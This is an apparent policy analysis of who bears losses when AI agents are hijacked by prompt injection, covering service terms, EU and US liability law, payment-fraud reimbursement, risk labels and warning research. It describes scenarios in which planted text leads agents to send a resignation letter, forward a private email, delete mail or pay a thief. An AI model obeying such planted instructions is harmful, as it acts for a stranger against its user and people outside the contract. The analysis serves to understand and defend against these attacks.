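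Limits on what an agent may do are easier to enforce. An inspector can check the software to see whether an agent can send money after reading a stranger's text, and the answer doesn't change when attackers improve. A regulator could set such limits for the few actions that cause permanent harm and apply a reasonableness test with published figures to the rest. Users would still lose some convenience, because the agent could sort their email and draft the replies but a person would have to send them.

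## What it means to shift a risk to the user

Risk transfer is an arrangement that moves a risk from the maker of a product to someone else. It may move the loss itself, the work of preventing it, or the legal responsibility for it. In the case of the resignation letter, the loss is the user's salary, and the work of prevention is anything that would have stopped the letter, such as reading every message before it goes out. Legal responsibility determines who has to compensate whom.

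The work of guarding against a loss, the legal responsibility for it and the loss itself can each shift separately. A bank customer has to keep a PIN secret and check statements, but the bank bears most of the loss if a thief uses the card. An employer is legally responsible when its delivery driver hits a cyclist, though an insurer may pay the bill. The loss from a hijacked agent usually falls on the user, even if no contract term assigns it to them. If the agent sends a damaging letter, for example, the user may lose their job and will bear that loss unless some rule obliges the maker to pay.

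OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on November 13, shift all three to users of dots, the company's always-on agents. Users are responsible for the actions a dot takes on their behalf and for its purchases. They must oversee it in a way that suits the task, which includes reviewing its actions and communications. They should promptly report any purchase errors to their bank or payment provider, which could pass part of the loss to a bank that did not help build the agent.

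### Consent, sharing and harm to outsiders

In February 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that some ChatGPT features that use the network carry risks the industry's safeguards don't yet fully address. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) says some users "may be comfortable taking on these risks", and the company thinks they should be able to decide for themselves.

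This is an appeal to informed consent, meaning agreement to run a risk one understands. Consent doesn't determine who pays for any resulting harm. A patient who agrees to surgery accepts that it may fail but can still sue a careless surgeon. An AI company could likewise let informed users turn on a risky feature and promise to compensate them if a stranger hijacked it.

Besides asking for consent, Anthropic tells users on its safety page for Claude in Chrome that they "remain responsible" for everything Claude does in the browser on their behalf, including messages sent, purchases made and data changed. The word "remain" implies that responsibility has not shifted, as if the user had clicked the buttons. That is reasonable when Claude carries out a user's badly worded request, but harder to defend when the instruction came from a stranger.

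Risk sharing leaves part of the loss with each side, so both have a reason to prevent it. In car insurance with an excess, for example, the driver still pays the first few hundred dollars.

None of these arrangements covers people who never agreed to them. For example, a hijacked agent might forward a stranger an email that the user's friend wrote about a divorce. A contract between the user and the AI company can settle which of them compensates the friend, but it can't remove any legal claim the friend has against either of them.

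Companies can be outsiders too. In an October letter, Amazon (2025) told Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes a shopping agent, that Perplexity was not authorised to enter Amazon's store or customers' accounts with disguised agents. The customers had asked the agent to shop for them, but they could not give permission on Amazon's behalf. Anthropic says users of its agent remain responsible for respecting websites' restrictions on automated access, so they could be drawn into a similar dispute.

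### When a transfer is fair

The buyer of a kitchen knife bears the risk of cutting a finger, and hardly anyone objects. The buyer understands the danger, can choose a safer knife, can keep fingers out of the way, and can prevent a cut more easily than the manufacturer can. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi built a theory of accident law on the last point in 1970, arguing that losses should generally fall on whoever can avoid them at the lowest cost. Users of AI agents are in a much worse position than knife buyers on all four points.

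The risk is hard to understand because attack rates for the same product vary so much from test to test. The contracts do little to clarify it. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examined the terms that EU consumers had to accept in November 2025 for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, DeepSeek and Mistral's Le Chat. Two people coded each service's terms against 59 questions and resolved their differences with an adjudicator. None of the 21 documents clearly described what the service did. The link to Copilot's terms led to a marketing page.

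Users can refuse the risk, but mostly by giving up the agent. Since June 2026, owners of personal ChatGPT accounts have been able to turn on Lockdown Mode, a set of deterministic controls. It limits or disables live web access, Deep Research, Agent Mode, live connections to other apps, and file downloads, which leaves the user with a chatbot. Anthropic recommends a less drastic option, a separate browser profile without access to bank, health or government accounts, which keeps the agent and removes much of the possible harm. This would be much harder with a dot, whose purpose is to work across the user's accounts.

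Before a task, users can limit the agent's access. Anthropic asks them to stop Claude during the task if it raises unrelated topics, opens unexpected sites or requests sensitive information, but a well-made injection may show none of these signs. Pandit and colleagues add that a model's output depends on how the company built the model and on the company's hidden instructions, so a user who gets a bad output can only change the input "and hope for the best". In an injection, the output also depends on an attacker's text, which the user may never see.

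Who is better placed to prevent the harm depends on the task. The user knows which emails are sensitive and decides which accounts to connect. The maker trains the model, runs the classifiers, can look for attacks across all its customers, and can update every copy at once. It might therefore be fair for a user who connects a brokerage account against clear advice to bear more of the loss. But whether a planted instruction works once the agent has read it depends almost entirely on the maker, so a clause that makes the user responsible for everything includes harm that the maker is better placed to prevent.

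Businesses meet these conditions better than consumers do. Constantin (2026), in *Deliverance AI says banks stay accountable when their AI agents fail*, interviewed Mick McNeil, the head of a London start-up that sells banks a system for controlling their agents. McNeil said no vendor could honestly promise to catch every injection, so his company assumes one will get through. With this system, the bank's administrators choose the agent's tools and data, can require a named person to approve important steps, and can stop every agent at once. A bank with those controls and a security department can reasonably carry more of the risk than someone who has just installed a browser extension.

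The companies could reply that a cheap subscription can't insure everyone's secrets, and that careful users would be paying for careless ones. In the invented example used earlier, hijacks cost users $400,000 a year and the product has a million subscribers, so compensating every victim would cost 40 cents per subscriber per year. If the remaining risk is as small as the published attack rates indicate, the maker should be able to cover it cheaply, at least in an ordinary year. If covering it is too expensive, users are taking on more risk than those rates indicate. The maker would still have to worry about false claims and about a single text that hijacks thousands of agents in one day.

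### What the terms of use provide

Consumer agreements generally put the risk on the user, though to different degrees. The table compares Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* and the Copilot terms Microsoft adopted in October 2025. OpenAI's *Service terms*, which include the clause on dots, are part of both OpenAI agreements.

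| Terms | Who is responsible for the agent's actions | Warranty | Most the maker will pay a consumer | Who covers the maker's costs if an outsider sues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The user | None | $100 or six months' fees, whichever is greater | The user |
| OpenAI, outside Europe | The user | None | $100 or 12 months' fees, whichever is greater | The user, if a business |
| OpenAI, in Europe | The user | Reasonable skill and care | No fixed cap | The user, if a business |
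| Microsoft, Copilot | The user, "solely" | None | Left to a separate agreement | The user |

In April 2026, Loyal Agents, a project on the duties that AI agents owe their users, compared the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and xAI's Grok. It found that all four shifted risk to the user without accepting any duty of loyalty, and that paying for a subscription made no material difference. If a subscriber who pays $20 a month loses $5,000, the most Anthropic would owe is $120 and the most OpenAI would owe is $240, and only if they were liable at all. Google caps its liability at $200 or 12 months' fees, according to Loyal Agents.

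Indemnity, the last column of the table, can cost a user far more than their own loss. If the friend with the divorce sued Anthropic over the forwarded email, the terms would require the user, who is also a victim, to pay Anthropic's damages and reasonable legal fees, because the claim arose from use of the agent. OpenAI requires this only of businesses, so a company can evidently sell agents to consumers without it.

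These clauses may not cover hijacking. Microsoft defines Actions as tasks that Copilot carries out "on your behalf at your request", but users don't request injections. Anthropic's definition covers actions on the user's behalf that are based on the user's inputs, and OpenAI's clause on dots also says "on your behalf". A user could argue that an agent sending a resignation letter written by a stranger was acting only on the stranger's behalf. Courts in Europe and America tend to interpret unclear consumer terms against the company that wrote them. Even if the argument succeeded, the user would still face separate clauses that disclaim warranties and cap damages.

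The version of Microsoft's Copilot terms that added rules for automated actions and shopping also described Copilot as "for entertainment purposes only". Microsoft planned to change that wording, according to ITPro's *Microsoft plans tweaks to Copilot terms claiming chatbot is for entertainment purposes*.

Besides limiting liability, the terms restrict how users can bring claims. Outside Europe, consumers who use OpenAI's services agree to private arbitration unless they opt out within 30 days of creating an account, and they give up the right to join a class action. They can still use small claims courts. If one planted text cost 10,000 people $300 each, few would think it worth bringing a claim alone. If the same lawyers filed all 10,000 claims together, the arbitrators would hear them in 200 batches of 50. Microsoft's American customers also accept arbitration and a class action waiver.

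European users get a better contract for the same product. OpenAI promises them reasonable skill and care, and it accepts responsibility, even when it has been diligent, for loss that was reasonably foreseeable when the user signed up. Loss from prompt injection is almost certainly foreseeable, because OpenAI has written that the problem is unlikely to be fully solved. But the clause that makes users responsible for their dots also applies to Europeans, and OpenAI's *Service terms* take precedence where they conflict with the European contract. A court would have to decide whether "responsible" means only that users answer to outsiders for what the dot did, or also that they give up any claim against OpenAI.

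### What European law leaves of these clauses

The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers pay for damage caused by their defective products, even if the manufacturer was not at fault. It applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, according to the European Parliament. *EU Product Liability Directive Reform* (Pliauskaite, 2024) says the directive covers software, including AI systems and software that runs as an online service. The directive therefore covers agents used only through a web page, which the Cyber Resilience Act does not.

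The directive forbids manufacturers to exclude or limit this liability by contract, so a $100 cap has no effect on a claim the directive covers. Warnings don't remove the liability either. In the final text from the Council of the EU (2024), the test for a defect is the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect, and a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. A security vulnerability can count as a defect. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

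It is less clear whether an agent is defective merely because someone can hijack it. The maker could argue that the public isn't entitled to expect something nobody can build. The claimant could answer that the public is entitled to expect the mitigations that do exist, such as a confirmation before an agent deletes a mailbox. A better product doesn't by itself prove a defect, so the claimant would need more than a rival with a lower attack rate.

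Manufacturers have a defence if scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect while they controlled the product, though member states may exclude this defence in certain cases. It depends on whether the defect could be discovered, not whether it could be fixed. Researchers have discussed prompt injection since 2022 and the companies warn customers about it, so the defence would be hard to use for prompt injection as a whole. A manufacturer might still try it for a wholly new kind of attack.

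Claimants have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, which is hard when the maker holds the logs. Courts can therefore order the maker to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if it refuses. They must also presume a defect after an obvious malfunction, such as the directive's example of a glass bottle that explodes in normal use. An agent that empties an inbox when asked for a summary might qualify. The new rules can also cover older products, because a software update that substantially changes a product's risks makes it a new product.

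The directive's main weakness for victims of prompt injection is that it covers only some kinds of damage. It covers death, injury (including psychological injury), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that people don't use for professional purposes. It leaves out purely financial loss and breaches of privacy. If a planted email made an agent delete a consumer's private messages, as in Anthropic's early test, the directive could apply, provided the messages were unrecoverable. It would not cover money sent to a thief, the friend's forwarded email or the salary lost through a letter of resignation.

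Other European laws fill some of these gaps. Data protection law gives people a right to compensation if a company's breach of the rules exposed their data. A 2019 directive requires digital services to be as secure as consumers can reasonably expect. A company can depart from that standard only if it tells the consumer specifically which characteristic falls short and the consumer accepts this expressly and separately, so a sentence in the general terms would not be enough. This comes close to a legal definition of informed consent to a known flaw. National law decides the damages for a breach.

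Courts can also strike out unfair terms. Pandit and colleagues argue that the terms they studied are potentially unfair because they give users responsibilities they have no means of fulfilling, though no court has to accept that argument. All this depends on national legislation. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* found member states at very different stages of transposition in mid-2026, with Hungary having finished in December 2025.

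### American law, lawsuits and insurers

Product liability in the United States is mostly state law, and many courts follow a restatement that the American Law Institute published in 1998. A design is defective under the restatement if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk and omitting that alternative made the product not reasonably safe. Because the alternative does not have to remove the risk, a claimant could accept that prompt injection has no fix and still argue that the agent should have asked before sending money. A warning cannot replace a reasonably safe design under the restatement, although an adequate warning does defeat a claim that the maker failed to warn.

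A maker's best defence may come from an older restatement, published in 1965, which recognised "unavoidably unsafe" products. Its main example was the rabies vaccine, which could have terrible side effects but prevented a fatal disease. Such a product was not defective if it was properly prepared and came with a proper warning. Courts have mostly limited this exception to drugs and medical products, and it would be hard to justify for an agent that files expense reports.

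American product liability has much the same gap as the European directive. Under the economic loss rule, someone who has lost only money must generally sue under the contract, where the disclaimer and the cap apply. The terms of use therefore protect the maker best against purely financial losses, which are the losses injections are most likely to cause.

The closest lawsuits concern other harms. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over the design of Character.AI's chatbot to proceed after a teenager's death, but the parties settled in January 2026, before trial. TechRound reports that an insurance company later sued OpenAI in Illinois, alleging harm after ChatGPT told one of the insurer's customers that her lawyer was gaslighting her about a settlement. The insurer wasn't the one using ChatGPT, so a maker can face claims from parties not bound by its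 terms, whether or not those claims succeed.

Insurers could spread the losses, but some have been withdrawing cover. Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in business liability policies from January 2026. In late 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that several large insurers had sought regulators' permission to exclude AI risks. An executive at the broker Aon said the industry could absorb a loss of several hundred million dollars at one company, but not thousands of simultaneous losses caused by one AI provider's mistake. A flaw shared by a million identical agents could cause losses of that second kind. A business that accepts responsibility for its agent can't assume its ordinary policy will pay without checking for these exclusions. Some specialist insurers do sell cover for AI errors.

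### Who pays for payment fraud

Nobody can eliminate payment fraud either, and lawmakers have had half a century to decide who should bear the losses. They developed the rules for stolen cards separately from those for customers who are tricked into sending money themselves.

In the United States, a 1978 law limits what a customer loses when someone uses their bank card without permission. The limit is $50 if the customer reports the missing card within two business days of noticing, and $500 after that. The only losses with no limit are later ones that the customer could have prevented by reporting a suspicious transaction within 60 days of the statement. When a customer disputes a withdrawal, the bank has to show that the customer authorised it. Customers have to check statements and report problems, but the bank bears most of the loss.

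In the 1980s and early 1990s, when customers of British banks complained of withdrawals they had not made, the banks could usually insist that cash machines were secure and that the customer must be mistaken or lying. In 1993, Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, documented how wrong this was. Some frauds needed only a dishonest employee or a discarded receipt.

Anderson and Tyler Moore reported in *Science* in 2006 that British banks had spent more on security than American ones and suffered more fraud. They blamed moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the cost. Bank staff knew that nobody would take complaints seriously, so they became careless. A comparison of two countries can't rule out other causes, and a bank that denies fraud exists is unlikely to count it well. Still, the comparison is some evidence that shifting a loss to customers can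 make the loss bigger. Britain has since changed its rules, and a bank must now normally refund an unauthorised payment unless it can show fraud or gross negligence by the customer.

The second kind of fraud, the authorised push payment scam, is closer to prompt injection because the customer is the confused deputy. A fraudster poses as a builder, a lover or the bank and persuades the victim to transfer money. The victim makes the payment with their own password, so the rules on unauthorised payments don't protect them. From 2019 many British banks reimbursed victims under a voluntary code, but a victim's chances of getting the money back depended heavily on which bank was involved.

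Since October 7, 2024, Britain's Payment Systems Regulator has required reimbursement for most such transfers between British accounts. It works like this:

1. The victim reports the scam to their own bank, which normally has five business days to pay, up to £85,000 per claim.
2. The bank may keep back an excess of up to £100.
3. The bank that received the stolen money pays half the cost.
4. A bank can refuse a customer who took part in the fraud or was grossly negligent. It can't use negligence or the excess against a customer whose vulnerability made the scam harder to resist.

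Three parties share the risk. The bank that let a fraudster open or use an account pays half the bill, where previously it had little reason to care about the fraud.

Victims probably recovered more of their money under the new rules. In 2023, banks returned 62% of the money lost to these scams, according to the trade body UK Finance. In the first three months of the new rules, 86% of the money in eligible claims was repaid, according to the regulator. The two figures are not directly comparable because the second excludes claims outside the scheme's scope.

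Reimbursement moved the loss to the banks, but it is less clear whether it reduced fraud. UK Finance recorded 20% fewer cases in 2024 than in 2023, but the new rules covered only the last quarter of 2024. In the first half of 2025, cases fell another 8% from a year earlier, while losses rose 12% to £257.5 million, largely because of investment scams. The fall in cases doesn't fit well with critics' prediction that customers who expected a refund would stop taking care. However, people may be more careless with large sums than small ones, and nobody knows what would have happened without the rules.

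Banks complain that most of these scams begin on social media and other online platforms that don't contribute to the refunds. AI agents could put banks in the same position. Suppose a hijacked agent pays a thief from the user's account. An American bank might argue that the user authorised the payment by giving the agent access, since the 1978 law doesn't protect customers from people they gave their card to. In Britain, it's unclear whether such a payment would count as unauthorised or as a scam, because the fraudster deceived the agent and the customer knew nothing about it. If the bank has to refund the customer and can't recover the money from the AI company, that company has no financial reason to prevent the next hijack, even though it is best placed to do so.

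A reimbursement scheme for agents could follow the British design, with the AI company in place of the receiving bank. The company would pay part of each loss, and the log of tool calls would help show whether the user's request or a planted text led to the payment. This would work for purchases and transfers, where the loss is money, but it would do little for the friend whose email went to a stranger, because a refund can't make the message private again.

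## Preview and risk labels

Users are more likely to notice a word beside a product's name, such as "preview" or "beta", than a clause in its terms of use. A preview label means that a product is unfinished. Since February 2026, OpenAI has put a separate label on features it considers risky. Companies often conflate being unfinished with being dangerous, although an unfinished product can be safe and risks can remain long after a product is finished.

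### What the words mean

No common standard defines these labels. In practice companies use them roughly like this:

| Label | Who gets access | Support or warranty | What testing continues | When the label ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research preview | Anyone from a chosen group to the whole public | Little or none | The company studies how people use the product and how it fails | When the company thinks it has learned enough |
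| Beta | Usually every eligible customer who wants it | Usually less than businesses get for finished products | Users find faults in a nearly complete product | At general availability, rarely on a fixed date |
| Experimental | People who turn on a setting | Little or none, and the feature may disappear | The company finds out whether the feature is worth keeping | When the company adopts or drops it |
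| General availability | Every customer on the plan | The company's standard terms | Monitoring and attack tests | Not applicable |

The label "research preview" does not reliably show how many people can use a product. Anthropic's research preview of Claude for Chrome began with 1,000 people from a waiting list, all subscribers to a plan that cost up to $200 a month, according to eWeek's *Claude-for-Chrome Pilot* (2025). OpenAI had used the same label in November 2022 for the first version of ChatGPT, which was free and open to anyone who signed up.

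One product can also have several labels at once. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas*, the browser launched worldwide for individual users on macOS with no label, while its agent was "in preview" for paying customers and the whole browser was "in beta" for businesses. OpenAI invited new users to import their saved passwords and browsing history. Its *ChatGPT Atlas for Enterprise* page advised companies to start with a small group, use non-sensitive test data and avoid production credentials (the passwords and keys that open a company's working systems). In mid-2026 that page still described Atlas as "early access" and not covered by OpenAI's SOC 2 and ISO attestations, which are independent auditors' reports on its security. A planted instruction is no less dangerous to someone browsing at home, so companies probably get stricter advice because their security departments ask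 for it.

Labels change a business customer's contract more than a consumer's. OpenAI's help page *Elevated Risk labels* says that labelled features are offered outside the "standard representations and warranties" for its generally available services, which a business may have negotiated for. Outside Europe, a consumer's agreement with OpenAI contains no warranty, so the label doesn't remove one. A product can also lack some assurances after it opens to every paying customer. Anthropic excludes Claude in Chrome from the agreement it signs with American health organisations about patient data, even after an administrator has turned the extension on.

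### OpenAI's Elevated Risk labels

On February 13, 2026, OpenAI announced a standard "Elevated Risk" label for what it called a short list of existing capabilities in ChatGPT, Atlas and its programming agent, Codex. Its icon is an exclamation mark inside a shield. OpenAI's example was the setting that gives Codex internet access, for instance to look up documentation. The label appears beside the switch, with an explanation of what the setting changes, what risks it may introduce and when it is appropriate. Prompt injection is the most common of those risks, according to the help page.

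By June 2026 at least two other features had the label. One is the Codex mode that runs without a sandbox or approval prompts, which OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* also marks as not recommended. The other is ChatGPT's developer mode, which lets the model use outside tools that can change or delete data. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Developer mode* calls it "powerful but dangerous". The February announcement named only Codex's internet access, so it isn't clear whether OpenAI labelled the other two then or later. In September the help page recorded no removals. But it doesn't list the labelled features, so users would notice a missing label only if they remembered seeing it.

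Developer mode has both a preview label and a risk label. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper*, written for corporate customers, calls it "a beta feature" and "powerful" without adding "but dangerous", although it does advise administrators to watch for prompt injection. Much of the risk comes from the feature's purpose, which is to connect a model to tools that OpenAI has not vetted, though "beta" suggests that it comes from unfinished work. By June 2026, OpenAI also let people add a server for such tools through its newer plugins page without developer mode, provided they acknowledged a risk warning for each server.

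OpenAI's condition for removing a label has become weaker. In February, OpenAI wrote that it "will remove" the label once security advances had "sufficiently mitigated those risks for general use". On its help page, it now writes that it "may remove" the label once it determines that the risks are "reasonably mitigated for users". The change from "will" to "may" could be only legal caution. Neither version specifies an attack success rate, a test or an outside judge.

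Both versions also require only mitigation, so OpenAI could keep its word and remove the label from Codex's internet access while prompt injection still had no fix. A developer who saw the label disappear might reasonably conclude that the problem had gone away, when only OpenAI's opinion of how much of it remained had changed. Removing the label from the Codex mode without a sandbox would be even odder, because that mode is designed to run without protection.

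A danger label next to a switch is better than a general notice that the product is in beta, because it identifies a risk while the user can still decline it. In Europe, a label that names prompt injection and requires a click might come close to the separate, specific acceptance that the 2019 directive on digital services demands.

### Whether a label justifies an early release

The case for releasing an agent early under a label is roughly that nobody can find every flaw in a laboratory, so some people have to use the product before it is ready. By this reasoning, those people have agreed to take part if the label is clear, few people are exposed and only briefly, and everyone who comes later gets a better product.

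This is a good argument for many kinds of software, but it depends on limited access, a short preview period, and the developer fixing the flaw before removing the label.

Companies have not kept access to browser agents limited for long. Anthropic expanded access from 1,000 testers to all of its paying customers in less than four months, and it still labeled that last release a beta. OpenAI offered the preview of its Atlas agent to every Plus, Pro and Business subscriber on the first day. Anthropic at first selected testers whose accounts held little of value, but a company no longer makes that selection once any subscriber can join.

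The preview period has not been especially short. In November 2026, fifteen months after the pilot began, Anthropic described the extension as "in beta in the Chrome browser" but simply as available in Claude Cowork and Claude Code. The agent reads the same web in all three. A user who took the beta label as a measure of danger would wrongly think that switching from Chrome to Cowork or Claude Code reduced the danger.

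The last premise is false for prompt injection, a permanent risk that the label presented as temporary. When the pilot began, Anthropic wrote that "some vulnerabilities remain to be fixed" before general availability. Most readers would take this to mean that a generally available product would no longer have the problem. The promise was fair in a narrow sense, because the company could and did stop particular attacks, such as the email about "mailbox hygiene". But all paying customers can now use the extension, and Anthropic still warns them that the risk is not zero.

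Two days before Anthropic announced the pilot, Willison wrote that he expected the whole idea of an agentic browser extension to be "fatally flawed" and impossible to build safely. If he is right, no preview, however long, will make such an extension safe. Even if he is wrong, as Anthropic evidently believes, a developer needs a plan for ending the preview that doesn't depend on waiting for a fix.

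The best defense of staged release is that it produces measured improvement, whether or not it leads to a fix. The safeguards Anthropic added in the three months after the August launch cut the success rate of attacks on Opus 4.5 from 7.6% to 1.4%, so people who joined in December were safer than those who joined in August.

It is less clear that the gain came from the pilot. Anthropic had said it would use what it learned from testers to improve its classifiers and models, but it was also running its own attack tests throughout, and the figures don't separate the effects of the two. A company can run such tests without a public preview, as OpenAI does with GPT-Red. It could strengthen its case for a preview by publishing how many kinds of attack it first saw in testers' sessions. The gain was also partly specific to the test that measured it, since the same safeguards later did much worse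 against harder attacks.

Measured improvement justifies a label that means the product is changing quickly, but not one that means it will be safe when finished. A company could avoid the confusion by using two separate labels. The maturity label would end on a stated date or after a stated test. The danger label would stay for as long as the vulnerability class has no fix, with the current attack success rate beside it.

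### Gmail and Tesla

Gmail was in beta from April 2004 until July 2009. People needed an invitation at first, but from 2007 anyone could join, and businesses were paying for a version with guaranteed 99.9% uptime. By then users could learn almost nothing from the label. Google dropped it because large companies disliked relying on something that sounded like a trial, and added a setting for users who missed the label to put the word "beta" back under the logo.

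Gmail's long beta did little harm, since Google could repair most faults and users who lost access usually got it back. But it helped teach people to ignore the word "beta" on popular products. An AI company that uses the word as a serious warning has to overcome that habit.

Tesla released software that steered cars, called "Full Self-Driving Beta", to a small group of customers in October 2020 and, by late 2022, to any buyer of the option in North America who asked for it. Drivers had to supervise the car at all times, but other people on the road had not agreed to take part in the test. AI agents can also expose people who never agreed to test them, as when a hijacked agent forwards a private email from a user's friend.

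American regulators treated Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta like any other product. In February 2023 Tesla recalled about 363,000 cars after the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration found that the software could, for example, drive straight ahead from a turn-only lane. Tesla disagreed with the agency's analysis but released a software update to fix the problem. An AI company could release an update for prompt injection just as fast, but it would only reduce the risk, because the vulnerability has no known fix.

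In 2024 Tesla replaced "Beta" with "(Supervised)" in the name of its Full Self-Driving software. The new label was better in one respect, because it describes what the driver has to do and doesn't imply that supervision will soon be unnecessary. The rest of the name remained in dispute. California's Department of Motor Vehicles had accused Tesla in 2022 of misleading advertising, and argued that a disclaimer about supervision did not make up for a misleading name. An administrative judge largely agreed, and the department adopted the finding in December 2025. Two months later, after Tesla changed its marketing, the department dropped its threat to suspend the company's sales licence.

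The courts have not settled what legal effect the beta label has. It did not keep Tesla out of court in two recent cases, though neither depended on the word "beta". In August 2025 a federal judge let Californian buyers sue as a group over Tesla's claims that their cars had the hardware to drive themselves. That ruling was procedural and did not decide who was right. The same month, a Miami jury found Tesla one third responsible for a death in a 2019 crash and ordered it to pay about $243 million. That case concerned Autopilot, an older system whose steering function Tesla also called a beta. The jury assigned the rest of the blame to the driver, who had been looking for his dropped phone when the car crashed. Tesla contested the verdict.

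### Unfinished software under the Cyber Resilience Act

Article 4 of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act stops member states from blocking unfinished software that fails the Act's security requirements, on two conditions. The maker may offer the software only "for a limited period required for testing purposes", and must include a visible sign that it does not comply with the Act and will be available only for testing. The preamble gives alpha versions, beta versions and release candidates as examples. It adds that the maker should assess the risks first, meet the security requirements as far as possible, and not force users to upgrade to a test version.

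Suppose a company sells the browser extension from the earlier example to subscribers for $20 a month and calls it a research preview. From December 11, 2027, the rule would apply like this:

1. If the extension meets the Act's requirements, the company doesn't need Article 4 and can call the product whatever it likes. This is possible if prompt injection as a class does not count as a "known exploitable vulnerability".
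2. If the extension does not comply, the word "preview" is not enough. The sign has to state the non-compliance outright, which few companies would want to print beside a price.
3. Charging money does not rule out the exemption by itself, because the Act treats paid and free supply alike. What subscribers do with the product is a bigger obstacle. Someone who pays for an agent to answer real email is using it, not testing it.
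4. The period has to be limited. The Act sets no number of months, only the time needed to test and gather feedback. A company that planned to keep the label until prompt injection was fixed could not say when that would be.

OpenAI advises businesses to try Atlas with a small group and test data, which is much closer to what Article 4 allows than a preview open to every subscriber.

A company that launches a product before the deadline has to comply with the Act only if it substantially modifies the product afterwards, according to the European Commission's *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025), which give the staff's view and are not binding. In the FAQs' example of a television from mid-2027, an update that stops its apps crashing would not bring it under the Act, but one that lets it control other devices in the home would. Agents gain abilities of that sort every few months. The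 company also could not rely on a stable version's approval to cover a preview with extra functions, because the Commission's later guidance, as Orrick summarises it, treats variants with different functions as distinct products.

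## Warnings and approval prompts

Unlike a preview label, which describes a product, a warning is a request for the user to do something, and it prevents harm only if the user does it. Companies that sell agents use three kinds of warning.

A general warning covers the whole product and usually appears on a help page. For example, Anthropic advises Claude in Chrome users to start with websites they trust and avoid unfamiliar ones. A switch-on warning, such as the Elevated Risk label beside the setting that gives Codex internet access, appears when the user enables a feature. An approval prompt is a dialog where the user can allow or refuse one action, such as sending an email, before the agent takes it.

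Researchers often study warnings with a model by the psychologist Michael Wogalter. In this model, a person has to notice the warning, understand it, believe it, care about the risk and then act. As Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012), in *Android Permissions*, point out, a failure at any step makes the later ones irrelevant. The three kinds of warning make different demands:

| Warning | What the user must notice | What the user must understand | What the user must be able to do |
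|---|---|---|---|
| General | The help page, and later the moment when its advice applies | Which pages could carry a stranger's text | Avoid those pages or stop the agent in time |
| Switch-on | The label beside the setting | What the feature could expose in tasks not yet planned | Leave the feature off and still get the work done |
| Approval prompt | This prompt, among many that look like it | What the action will do and whether the task calls for it | Refuse before the action takes effect |

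The general warning requires the most of users, because they read it long before the danger arises. Its advice is also hard to apply to prompt injection, because the resignation-letter attack would arrive through a webmail site, which is about as trusted as a website can be.

### Browser warnings that people heed

Security specialists used to assume that people ignore warnings. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) tested this by counting how often people clicked through 25.4 million warnings that Chrome and Firefox had shown to users who shared their usage data. These warnings fill the browser window and appear when there is some chance of a false alarm. If the browser is certain of an attack, it blocks the page outright.

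| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| The site may install malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| The site may be a phishing page | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| The site has failed to prove its identity | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Most people heeded the first two warnings, which were nearly always right. The third, a certificate warning, can mean that someone is intercepting the connection, but often the site's owner has just misconfigured the server, and the browser usually can't distinguish the two.

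Chrome repeated its certificate warning on every visit to a faulty site, whereas Firefox remembered the user's exception by default. The repetition may have led Chrome users to pay less attention to the warnings. It also inflated Chrome's click-through rate, because someone who kept returning to the same site was counted each time. Within Chrome, people clicked through the most common certificate error 81.8% of the time and the much rarer expired certificate error 57.4% of the time. Akhawe and Felt suggest that an expired certificate surprises people because the site used to work.

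Making a warning more tedious to dismiss did not seem to help. Chrome's malware warning took two clicks to bypass and Firefox's took one, yet more people bypassed Chrome's. Interrupting the user does help. In an earlier laboratory experiment that Akhawe and Felt describe, researchers sent imitation phishing emails to 60 people. Among those who clicked the link and saw Internet Explorer's passive warning, which didn't block the page, 90% fell for the attack. The rate was 45% with Internet Explorer's interrupting warning and zero with Firefox's.

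Warnings also work better when the safe choice is clear. In 2014 Google redesigned Chrome's certificate warning so that its layout steered people towards leaving the site. The share who heeded it rose from 37% to 62%, even though people still didn't understand the threat well.

Approval prompts interrupt the user, but they are frequent, and most concern actions that the user wants. The software also can't highlight refusal as the safe choice, because refusing everything would stop the agent from working. It prompts the user because it can't determine which choice is right.

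### Android permissions and habituation

Android phones used to list everything an app could access before installing it, and that screen is the nearest precedent for a warning shown when a user switches on an agent. Felt and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users and watched another 25 install apps in a laboratory. In each group, 17% paid attention to the list. They found that 42% of the laboratory participants didn't know the lists existed, and that only 3% of the survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what specific permissions allowed.

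The list appeared after the user had pressed "Download", and the user could only accept everything or give up the app. A warning shown when users turn on an agent also comes after they have decided they want the feature.

A fifth of the laboratory participants could describe a specific occasion when they had cancelled an installation because of a permission. Felt and colleagues thought that this careful minority might protect other users by writing reviews, since everyone installs the same app. Approval prompts don't offer that protection, because each one concerns one person's task at one moment and nobody else can have reviewed it.

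Habituation is a weakening response to something repeated. Schneier on Security's *How We Become Habituated to Security Warnings on Computers* quotes the abstract of a brain-imaging study in which activity in the brain's visual areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning and kept falling after that. *Tuning out security warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) followed people for longer, combining brain scans and eye tracking with a three-week field experiment. Attention fell over a working week, though it partly recovered between days. In the field experiment, people heeded permission warnings much less by the end.

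The decline was much slower when the warning kept changing its appearance. An AI company could easily vary its prompts in the same way, which would probably make people look at them for longer. But users would still have to know whether the action is a good idea.

These findings count against telling users to concentrate harder, because the drop after a single repetition suggests that much of habituation happens without users deciding to be careless.

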